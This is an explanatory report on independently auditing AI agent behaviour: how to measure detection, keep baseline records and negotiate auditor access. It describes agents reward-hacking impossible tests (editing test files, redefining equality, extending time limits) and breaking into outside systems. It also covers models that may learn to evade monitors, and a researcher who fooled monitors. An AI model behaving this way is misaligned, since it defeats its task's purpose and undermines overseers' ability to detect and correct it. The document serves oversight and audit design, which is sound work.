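# Independent audits of AI agent behaviour: what they cover, what they detect and what they add to operator review

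## What an independent audit of agent behaviour is, and what to measure

In an independent audit of agent behaviour, someone other than the people who run the AI agents examines what those agents did or would do. An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent uses a tool, takes in the result and chooses the next step without asking anyone. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the agents and is responsible for them. It may be the company that developed the model, a firm that deploys it, or an institute that tests it.

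A *transcript* is the record of one agent run. It contains the instructions, the agent's actions and the results its tools returned. It also includes the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers, if the operator keeps it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that intent often appears in this reasoning before it shows in the agent's actions. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gives the same final answer as an agent that never considered it.

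### A small case

For example, in an experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), a coding agent receives one file with an unfinished function and another with tests. Its instructions are to write the function so that the tests pass, and to leave the test file alone. Some of the test files contradict themselves. One line might expect the answer 4 for a certain input while another expects 5 for the same input, so the agent can't write a function that passes both without cheating.

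ImpossibleBench is a collection of coding tasks that contain a contradiction, so nobody can pass them legitimately. A good programmer would report the contradiction, but frontier models often find a way to pass anyway, according to *Truthgate* (2026), which summarises the benchmark's results. The plainest method is to edit the test file. A model may also redefine what "equal" means, so that any answer matches the expected one, or store a record of earlier calls, so that the function can return 4 the first time and 5 the second. An automated scorer that only counts passes will record a success in each case. Ignorance of the rules doesn't always explain this behaviour, since *The Verification Horizon* (2026) records an agent that acknowledged the constraint on it and still wrote a file into the test directory.

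All of these acts are *circumvention*, which means getting round a restriction, an instruction or the purpose of a task. Most are also *reward hacking*, which means raising a score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Circumvention is not reward hacking when there is no score to raise, as when an agent uses a forbidden password to finish its work sooner.

### Operator review and the kinds of audit

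*Operator review* is everything the operator does to notice misbehaviour. It includes monitors that check an agent's actions as they happen, automated scans of finished transcripts, people who read a sample of those transcripts, and staff who report odd behaviour. In the coding case, a monitor might raise an alert whenever an agent writes to the test file.

An *audit* is an examination of agent behaviour, with a stated scope, by someone other than those who run the agents. Operator review continues for as long as the agents run, whereas an audit covers named agents, dates and questions and then ends. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims, which includes its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The paper's two arguments for bringing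 in outsiders also apply to agent behaviour. People inside a company tend to share assumptions, and the company has a commercial interest in concluding that its precautions are sufficient. These are good reasons to expect that an audit will find something the operator missed, but how much it finds has to be measured.

An audit is external if people outside the operator conduct it, and *model-based* if AI models search the transcripts or conduct the tests. When an operator's internal audit department uses a language model to search last month's transcripts, the audit is model-based but not external. An outside specialist who reads two hundred transcripts by hand is conducting an external audit that is not model-based. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was both. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study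 AI risk, worked at OpenAI's offices and had AI agents do much of the reading, though they described the agents as often unreliable.

Audits also differ in the material they use. An audit of past behaviour reads the records of earlier runs, while a test puts an agent into a situation the auditor has chosen and observes what it does. Records of ordinary work show real conduct, but only what happened to occur and was logged. A test can create a situation that arises once in a hundred thousand runs and repeat it fifty times, but the auditor cannot easily infer from it how the agent behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research makes this point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The same report describes a growing worry about *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The two kinds of audit can overlap,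 because a testing institute's runs leave transcripts that another party can later audit as past behaviour.

Independent audits of agent behaviour became practical in 2026. Outsiders could observe working agents when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. NPR reported that in September executives of six large technology companies signed a pledge that included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trace the demand for audits to that year's agent incidents, litigation over chatbots and recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union.

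### What "unanticipated" means

Circumvention is *unanticipated* when neither the monitor's rules nor the auditor's instructions described that kind of act beforehand. Whether an act qualifies depends on those texts, not on how ingenious it was. The monitor's rules may describe an act that the auditor's instructions omit, or the reverse.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a published program. The operator's monitor flags only edits to the test files and downloads of the official fix. The auditor's job is to flag any change to the tests or to the software that runs them.

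| What the agent does | In the monitor's rules? | In the auditor's brief? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a failing test | Yes | Yes |
| Downloads the official repair and copies it | Yes | No |
| Lengthens a time limit in the test software's settings | No | Yes |
| Returns an object that counts as equal to any expected answer | No | No |

All of these acts are plausible. *The Verification Horizon* lists copying official repairs among the shortcuts open to coding agents. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reward-hacking detectors, gives the altered time limit as a typical case. Only the object that equals everything is fully unanticipated. The altered time limit shows an easier way for an audit to be useful. An auditor doesn't need to be more perceptive than the operator if the auditor has a different list of things to check.

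Catch-all instructions make it hard to tell which kinds of act were anticipated. A brief that reads "flag anything that defeats the purpose of the task" covers every row of the table without describing any of them. A workable convention is to call a kind of act anticipated only if the text names the mechanism, or names a class so narrow that a reader could have listed the mechanism from it. Some cases will still require judgement. The convention also requires both parties to write down and date their instructions before anyone looks at the transcripts, because tricks seem foreseeable once somebody has described them.

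Unanticipated acts can still be detected. A language model searching for edited tests may also flag a strange comparison function, and Dubois and colleagues advise giving such a model an "other" category for cases that fit none of the listed ones. Signals not tied to a particular trick can also help. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK AI Security Institute learned of one 2026 episode from unusual network traffic, when no purpose-built monitor was watching the test. Kirgis and colleagues argue that even the most rigorous evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will discover, so auditors need to measure separately how well they detect shortcuts missing from their lists.

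### Coverage, detection rate, precision and added value

Four quantities describe how well an audit did. *Coverage* is the share of relevant agent activity that the audit examined. The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of real incidents in the examined activity that the audit found. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real incidents. *Added value* is any findings or changes to decisions that operator review would not have produced in time.

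Suppose 100 incidents of circumvention occur in a month, spread evenly over the agents' activity. An audit examines 40% of that activity, which contains 40 of the incidents, and detects half of them, or 20. The operator already knew of 15 of those, so 5 are new to the operator.

Coverage is 40% and the detection rate is 50%, so the audit found 20% of the month's incidents. "The audit detected half of the incidents" would be true of the activity it examined but far too high for the whole month. Of the 80 incidents it missed, 60 occurred in activity that nobody on the audit team looked at, and only wider access would have helped find them. The other 20 were in transcripts that the audit did examine, so finding them would have required a better search. A different audit could also find 20 incidents by examining a fifth of the activity and missing nothing in it.

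This arithmetic assumes that incidents are spread evenly. If the operator picks the 40% and happens to pick weeks with few incidents, the auditor may be able to find at most 10 incidents instead of 40. The percentage also depends on the unit, because an audit that reads 40% of runs but skips the longest may cover far less than 40% of the agents' actions. Quan and colleagues left transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) out of their main evaluation, and an audit with the same cut-off would miss every run above that length. Missing context also limits what an auditor can detect. If the transcript lacks the line that told the coding agent to leave the test file alone, the auditor cannot tell whether an edit to that file was a violation or was permitted.

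Authentic records can be incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives the example of a system that cuts a file short at a size limit and then computes a digital fingerprint of what remains. The fingerprint is correct and anyone can verify it, but it covers only the first part of the file. Similarly, proof that nobody tampered with a set of transcripts does not show how much of the agents' activity the set contains.

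A single detection rate also averages over different kinds of act. If 20 of the 40 incidents within reach are edits to test files and the other 20 are objects made to compare as equal to everything, an audit that catches every edit and none of the objects scores 50%. An audit that catches half of each gets the same score, although the first audit is useless against the objects, the kind of act nobody had described. Real detectors' accuracy also varies by kind of act. In tests by Quan and colleagues, the four stronger language models among those they ran on every dataset correctly classified direct tampering with the scoring code in 98 to 100% of cases, but manipulation of the surrounding test environment in only 54 to 72%. The second range rests on at most 43 examples.

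Precision can vary while the other quantities stay the same. The audit in the example might have flagged 25 cases to find its 20 incidents, for a precision of 80%, or 200 cases, for a precision of 10%. When incidents are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Among the same detectors, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean examples and GPT-5 Nano 35.3%. Suppose these rates apply to 1,000 transcripts, of which 10 contain an incident, and each model finds all ten. The first model also raises about 22 false alarms, so roughly a third of its flags are real. The second raises about 350, so only 3% of its flags are real. How much this matters depends on the audit's purpose. Kirgis and colleagues argue that when an event is rare and a person can confirm it quickly, such as the deletion of a database, an auditor should accept false alarms in order to miss as little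 as possible. An auditor who wants to estimate how common a behaviour is has to control both kinds of error.

The added value can't be worked out from the other three figures, because it depends on what the operator already knew. In the example, 5 of the 20 incidents the audit found were new, but the number could have been anywhere from none to 20. Those 5 add proportionally more for an operator that knew of fewer incidents. One that knew of 15 in the whole month now knows of 20, a third more, while one that knew of 75 now knows of 80. If the first operator's knowledge had no connection with the audit's findings, it should have known of about 3 of the 20. It knew of 15, so the two were finding the same incidents.

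Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for the share of faults that two reviewers both miss. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is one half, both miss a quarter of the faults if their misses are uncorrelated. If their misses are perfectly correlated, both miss half, and the second reviewer finds nothing that the first missed. An outside auditor who searches with the same model and the same list as the operator's monitor could therefore report an excellent detection rate while finding almost nothing that the monitor missed.

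The number of new incidents found is still only a rough measure of how much an audit adds. Five new cases of a familiar trick add very little if the operator's next scheduled scan would have caught them. An audit can also add a great deal without finding any new incidents, if it shows that the operator had misread the cause of a known one and was about to apply the wrong fix.

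## Recording what the operator already sees

In the earlier example, the audit found 20 incidents and the operator already knew of 15, which left 5 new ones. The figure of 5 depends on the evidence that the operator knew of the other 15. Suppose staff had confirmed 9 of those before the audit began, while the other 6 had each triggered an automated flag that nobody had opened. The operator can say in good faith that its systems caught all 15, and the auditor can reply that nobody at the company knew about 11 of the 20. They can't resolve this disagreement without a record made before the audit.

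Under a strict definition, the operator knew of an incident on a given date if a person had by then read the evidence and classed it as an incident. An unread flag is a weaker kind of knowledge, and a stored transcript that nobody has examined is weaker still. The report should record these three cases separately.

The record should also predate any preparation for the audit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's own staff found it, but they came across the transcripts in August because they were assembling material for an outside review by METR. A record from July would list three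 incidents, so at least part of the credit for finding the fourth could go to the audit.

The record also needs discovery dates, to show how quickly the operator finds incidents unaided. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known, from April, went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident dated from January, so it took about seven months to discover.

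### The layers of operator review

Live blocking can stop an action after an agent requests it but before the computer carries it out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such control, which the company built for its evaluations after the July incidents. A classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags either, it stops the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

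Only live controls can stop an act before it happens, but they often have to act on little evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step of a run can look acceptable while the sequence produces an outcome nobody would have approved. Live controls also protect only the environments where they are installed. In training, an agent that loses reward whenever a control catches it may learn to avoid detection, and Anthropic modified the version of the control it uses in training for that reason. Blocked attempts can also be missing from the statistics unless the operator counts them.

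Automated scans check transcripts minutes to months after a run has finished, which developers call offline or asynchronous monitoring. Usually a language model reads each transcript and flags anything suspicious. Because this is expensive at scale, operators may scan only a sample or use a cheap filter to select transcripts for the model to read. Anthropic used a filter when it widened its search in August and September to about 481 million transcripts. The filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for a closer reading. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

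That search covered a huge volume of activity, but only for one kind of incident. Its first stage would have missed an agent that edited its tests without accessing the network. An auditor who records those transcripts as "monitored" should therefore also record what the monitor was searching for.

Human reviewers normally read only what the scans pass to them, so they miss whatever the scans miss. How soon they act depends on their backlog, and they can leave a flag unread or wrongly dismiss it. Anthropic had both problems with the tasks it uses to train its models. By spring 2026, reward hacks and faulty set-ups were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them, and reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged tasks as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training longer. The operator should count unread and dismissed flags separately, because hiring more reviewers would help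 only with the unread ones.

Staff and users also notice odd behaviour. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 listed informal monitoring during ordinary internal work and reports from outside users as separate layers. Someone watching an agent may spot a problem within minutes and doesn't need a list of forbidden acts, so these reports are a promising way to find circumvention that nobody anticipated. But nobody watches thousands of evaluation runs overnight, and a user who receives a working program has little reason to ask how the agent got it to work.

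Security alerts come from the machines and networks around the agent. They respond to logins, unusual traffic and changes to infrastructure, often while the activity is still under way, and can reveal things that no transcript records. The traffic that alerted the UK AI Security Institute in the episode mentioned earlier is one example. Cheating inside files the agent is allowed to edit is unlikely to trigger an alert. An operator's alerts also generally cover only its own systems, and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July took place in an outside company's test environment.

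Some activity never reaches the monitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no monitoring system received the traffic of about 50,000 contractors. The raw transcripts survived, and Anthropic later used a model to search them. The model flagged 1,197, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. The company examined 62 closely and found no clear malicious use.

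These were conversations, not necessarily agent runs, but the same thing could happen with agents. Anthropic's February report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so anyone who used it as a complete list of places to check would have missed them too. The company concluded that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems exist.

### Anthropic's account of its offline monitoring

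Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes in an appendix how the company monitors internal use of its models. The appendix separates asynchronous monitoring from blocking interventions, which include sandboxes (isolated computing environments), classifiers that stop actions, and reviews of proposed code changes. It covers monitoring of training and evaluation runs under a separate heading from the main system.

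The report distinguishes reversible threats from irreversible ones. This matters for offline monitoring because a scan that runs the next day may allow staff to undo a bad code change but cannot recover stolen data. Anthropic considers its safeguards likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from internal use when misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts. It calls mitigation only "somewhat likely" when misalignment is unknown and pervasive.

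Anthropic's offline monitoring does not cover all of its agent use. According to a commentary on the report (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company sampled only 0.2% of one category of activity, and every cyber incident behind its raised estimate of misalignment risk happened in that category. The category was probably evaluation runs. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them live, but had generally scanned only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

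At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitor scans one run in 500. If the sample is random, an agent would have to misbehave in about 350 separate runs before the operator had a 50% chance of scanning at least one of them, and the monitor would still have to detect the misbehaviour. The same commentary mentions an employee whose agent use was neither logged nor covered by the offline monitoring, a situation that leaves the operator with no monitoring record to check.

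The August report describes events up to 15 July. By 31 August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use involving its most capable models. An auditor would need a percentage instead of "most", and it would have to match the period being audited. An audit of June's runs, for example, has to use June's coverage, even if the operator has since started monitoring the uses it missed.

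The appendix covers evaluations of the offline monitoring separately. A common test uses *planted behaviour*, which is misbehaviour that the tester has put into a model or a set of transcripts so that the correct answer is known. One such test can yield several percentages. Suppose a tester plants 100 bad transcripts. The monitor flags 80, a second filter lets 60 through, and people read 45 of those and recognise 36 as incidents. The monitor's detection rate is 80%, but the whole process detects 36%. An auditor should ask for the count at every stage and compare the audit with the final figure, because the operator does not, in the strict sense, know about an incident if nobody reads the flagged transcript.

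METR tested the same monitoring another way, by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for some weeks and play the part of a misbehaving model (METR, 2026, June progress report). The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and concluded that current models would find the monitoring very hard to defeat. A model's nearest equivalent to those notes is its chain of thought, so this conclusion seems to depend on models continuing to write out their plans there and on the monitors reading them.

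Anthropic itself is unsure how long that will last. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company accepts that models may understand their oversight better than its researchers believe, and might then be able to exploit gaps in it. The public report leaves out specific weaknesses of the monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This is a reasonable precaution, but an auditor working on the baseline needs the complete version and the records behind it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal report to work from in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

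### OpenAI's account of a new monitor

OpenAI's post of 20 July describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and the company paused access. OpenAI then built a monitor that follows the whole run as it develops instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the alarm was false and the work should continue.

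The user knows the task better than anyone else in the company but also wants it finished, so a baseline record should include how often users let a paused session continue and how many of those decisions someone else checked.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. The post does not give the number of replays, catches or misses. OpenAI cautions that the model does not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in a replay, so the number of situations does not show how many chances the monitor had to catch something.

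In one of the misses, for no good reason, the model explored other machines in use and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. Another reviewer might not consider that minor, so an auditor should ask to see the misses as well as their severity ratings. The replays came entirely from misbehaviour that OpenAI had already noticed, so they are a fair test of whether the company has fixed known problems but provide little evidence about unanticipated circumvention.

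OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. How reassuring this is depends on the detection rate of its monitoring, which the post doesn't give. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was encouraged that internal monitoring had revealed incidents, but said that only deep access to internal systems could show whether models were learning to evade that monitoring.

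### The baseline record

The baseline record begins with a list of activity streams, meaning every distinct setting in which the operator's agents run. It should include work at contractors and outside testers, and any configuration or account that exempts activity from logging. The operator may forget some streams, so the auditor should check the total activity in the listed streams against figures that the monitoring team does not produce, such as computing bills or the number of requests to each model.

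Suppose a company called Norvale uses agents to write code and maintain its systems. It also tests new agents, partly at an outside firm. It completes its record for August on 1 September.

| Activity stream | Runs | Logged | Scanned | Flags | Flags read by a person | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff coding agents | 40,000 | 38,000 | 38,000 | 570 | 380 | 22 |
| Evaluation runs | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 60 | 6 |
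| Maintenance agents | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Runs at the outside tester | about 5,000 | by the tester only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Norvale could truthfully claim to scan 95% of its coding runs, but across all streams the figure is 26%. An auditor can't infer from the zero in the last row how the agents behaved at the outside tester, because nobody at Norvale checked.

Of the 22 known coding incidents, 19 came from the 380 flags that people read and 3 from staff reports. If the 190 unread flags contain incidents at the same rate, they include nine or ten more. An audit that reported these would give Norvale new information, but Norvale could have got the same information by paying someone to read the remaining flags.

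Norvale found 6 incidents in a random sample of 2,000 evaluation runs, which suggests about 300 in the full 100,000. Six is a small count, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 110 to 650. An auditor who scanned every evaluation run could find hundreds of new incidents with a monitor no better than Norvale's.

The record also needs the monitor's instructions, with their dates, and the results of any detection tests. In June Norvale planted 120 bad transcripts among those of its coding agents. The monitor flagged 89 of the 100 that showed kinds of act described in its instructions, and 7 of the 20 that showed other kinds. People eventually recognised 66 of the 120 as incidents, so the process as a whole detected 55%. The record should mention that Norvale rewrote the monitor's instructions on 3 August, because the June results apply to a version that was no longer in use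 for most of August.

Finally, the record lists incidents and open flags one by one. Three entries from Norvale's list show the dates it needs.

| What the agent did | Date | First signal | Confirmed by a person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a test file | 4 August | 5 August | 6 August | Automated scan |
| Entered a system outside its task | 11 August | 12 August | 26 August | Security alert |
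| Lengthened a time limit in the test software | 19 August | 20 August | Not yet | Automated scan |

The two sides would otherwise argue about cases like the altered time limit. Nobody at Norvale had read the flag by 1 September, so strictly speaking the company did not know of the incident. Whether it would have found out in time depends on how quickly its reviewers usually open flags. If they open most within three days and rarely return to older ones, a flag that had waited twelve days would probably have stayed unread.

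Operators don't always record how they first found a problem. In February Anthropic undid three days of a model's training after the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In its account, the company doesn't say whether a person or a tool first spotted the notes. An auditor would want to know, because a tool can repeat the same check on every later run, while a person may have spotted the notes by luck.

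At the start, the auditor needs to know each stream's volume and what share of it is monitored, to decide where to look. A third party should keep the list of incidents sealed until the auditor has submitted the findings, because an auditor who has read it will tend to search for the same things. Meanwhile, Norvale continues its normal review, records the date of everything it finds after 1 September, and notes whether a request from the auditor prompted the search.

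## Settling the auditor's access, independence and right to publish

Before an auditor can compare anything with the operator's baseline record, the auditor and the operator have to agree on what the auditor may examine, whom it may question and what it may publish. They negotiate scope first and publication last. Restrictions on scope and access mostly reduce what the audit covers, while the main effect of limiting publication is that the public has less to check.

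### Questions, dates and data

Suppose Norvale hires an auditor to find out whether its coding agents tampered with tests in August. On those terms the auditor has no reason to open the maintenance agents' transcripts, which Norvale doesn't scan either. The auditor may also have to keep quiet about a coding agent that broke into a colleague's account, since that isn't tampering with tests. Norvale could solve the second problem with a clause that lets the auditor report any serious misconduct, even if it falls outside the agreed question.

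Readers of a published audit also need to know what question it addressed. For example, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's assessment of the ability of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 to speed up AI research. The summary explicitly excludes the model's alignment (whether it follows the goals and limits its developer intended), so it isn't evidence that agents built on the model won't cheat.

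An audit's date range can also exclude incidents. An audit of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations that went back only to April would have missed the January break-in.

The auditor's working time matters just as much. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release. It narrowed its assessment and ended up with four, NPR reports. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An auditor with a fifth of the necessary time has to read less of the material, which shows up as lower coverage, or read it less carefully, which does not.

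The auditor should choose which transcripts it reviews. Norvale scanned 2,000 of its 100,000 evaluation runs in August and found 6 incidents. If it hands over those same 2,000 runs, the auditor can check how good Norvale's monitor is, but will find new incidents only where the monitor missed them. If the auditor instead draws 2,000 runs at random from the other 98,000 and searches them equally well, it should find about 6 incidents, all new to Norvale. A sample that Norvale selects by hand is the worst option, because the auditor can't tell what the remaining runs look like. The auditor should ask for an index of every run, with its date, length and model version, and draw the sample from that. Gaps in the index may also reveal missing records.

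### Models, raw reasoning and interviews

A transcript shows what an agent did once. To measure how often it would do so again, the auditor has to run the same model in the same situation, and the public version can be a poor substitute. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in the production ChatGPT setup. Suppose an internal agent attacks infrastructure in one run out of 100 and the product does so in one out of 10,000. An auditor who runs the product 500 times has about a 95% chance of seeing no attack. That result would be accurate for the product but would badly understate how often the internal agent attacks.

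How much an auditor can say about an agent's intent depends on access to its raw reasoning. When Norvale's agent lengthened a time limit in the test software, it may have believed the old limit was a mistake, or it may have wanted a failing test to pass. The action looks the same either way. The chain of thought might show which explanation is right, but a summary could easily omit the one revealing sentence. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the participating companies' most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

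Interviews can uncover activity that no record contains. Logging was off on the contractor platforms, so an outsider reading Anthropic's monitoring records would have found nothing wrong there. An engineer who knew this could have quickly told the outsider.

People have to feel free to talk, however. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. AI companies and evaluators had also been discussing whether company employees should watch outside teams work, according to a person familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The aim was to stop trade secrets from leaking. But if an observer sat in on interviews at Norvale, a reviewer would be unlikely to admit closing flags unread to clear a backlog.

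### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

METR set out what an auditor would need after a serious incident in a post of 28 July 2026, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions and the access METR asks for. The two lists are separate, but most of the questions depend on a particular kind of access:

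| Question | Access it depends on |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active? | Complete transcripts or environments; interviews with staff |
| How did the agent's reasoning develop, did it deceive anyone, and did copies of the model collude? | Complete transcripts, with the reasoning |
| Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances? | The ability to run the models in similar situations |
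| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, or did it emerge suddenly? | The ability to search the training data |
| Would the planned countermeasures fix the cause? | The ability to run the models and to study their training |

Investigators would search training data by giving a language model written instructions for sorting the records, for instance to count how often agents did something similar during training. METR also suggests *ablation*, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour changes. Ablation gives much stronger evidence of a cause than a count does, but somebody has to pay for the retraining.

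METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones to give the public the basic facts sooner. An investigator who has only transcripts can answer the first two questions in the table but has to guess at the rest. Even with everything on METR's list, an investigator starts from an incident somebody has already noticed. The proposal would help explain a known case of circumvention, and the search of training data might reveal related ones, but it is not a method for finding kinds that nobody has noticed.

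### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. The Spanish-language news site Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of the architecture of Anthropic's models.

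The team from METR holds the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | What evaluators can see | Right to publish | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None so far |
| Highest | Roughly what an employee can see | Similar to the middle level | METR |

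SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights.

The exception for customer data probably limits an audit of agent behaviour the most. Customers' agents do a great deal of work outside Anthropic's own projects, and an auditor without customer data can't read the transcripts of that work. The exception for model architecture should matter less, because an auditor can study what an agent did without knowing how its model is built.

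Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. These terms differ considerably from what Reuters reported about earlier talks. Two people familiar with those talks said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only its usual redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

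The six researchers also work under enforceable agreements that bar them from sharing Anthropic's secrets with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work on other projects with Anthropic. This leaves few people at METR who can check how the six interpret the evidence.

METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners are more independent. They work for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't choose different examiners or end the arrangement.

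### Who selects and pays the auditor

Anthropic lists economic and operational independence among the conditions an evaluator should meet. Its choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside team working inside the company, is hard to reconcile with that condition. Anthropic will pay directly for the work, which Accenture's AI business Faculty will lead. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to sell AI tools to businesses. An unfavourable report on Claude's behaviour could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture pointed to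 press releases that didn't address it.

METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It relies on donations, and in August METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But AI companies give it free access to their models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR has disclosed that this access and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees.

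This dependence can matter even if the companies threaten no one, because an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited to do the next assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Some overlap between evaluators and companies is also hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, points out that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

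To protect trade secrets, companies have considered barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This could make evaluators more dependent on their host, because they would have more to lose from a dispute with it. They also couldn't tell whether one company's agents behave worse than another's.

METR works unpaid and by invitation, but it has still publicly criticised a company that invited it. In November it wrote that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in the company's research, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. This example doesn't show how many criticisms evaluators soften or leave out.

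*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that measured that kind of distortion directly. The state required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years, and about half kept this system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff revisited a random selection of plants and repeated the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

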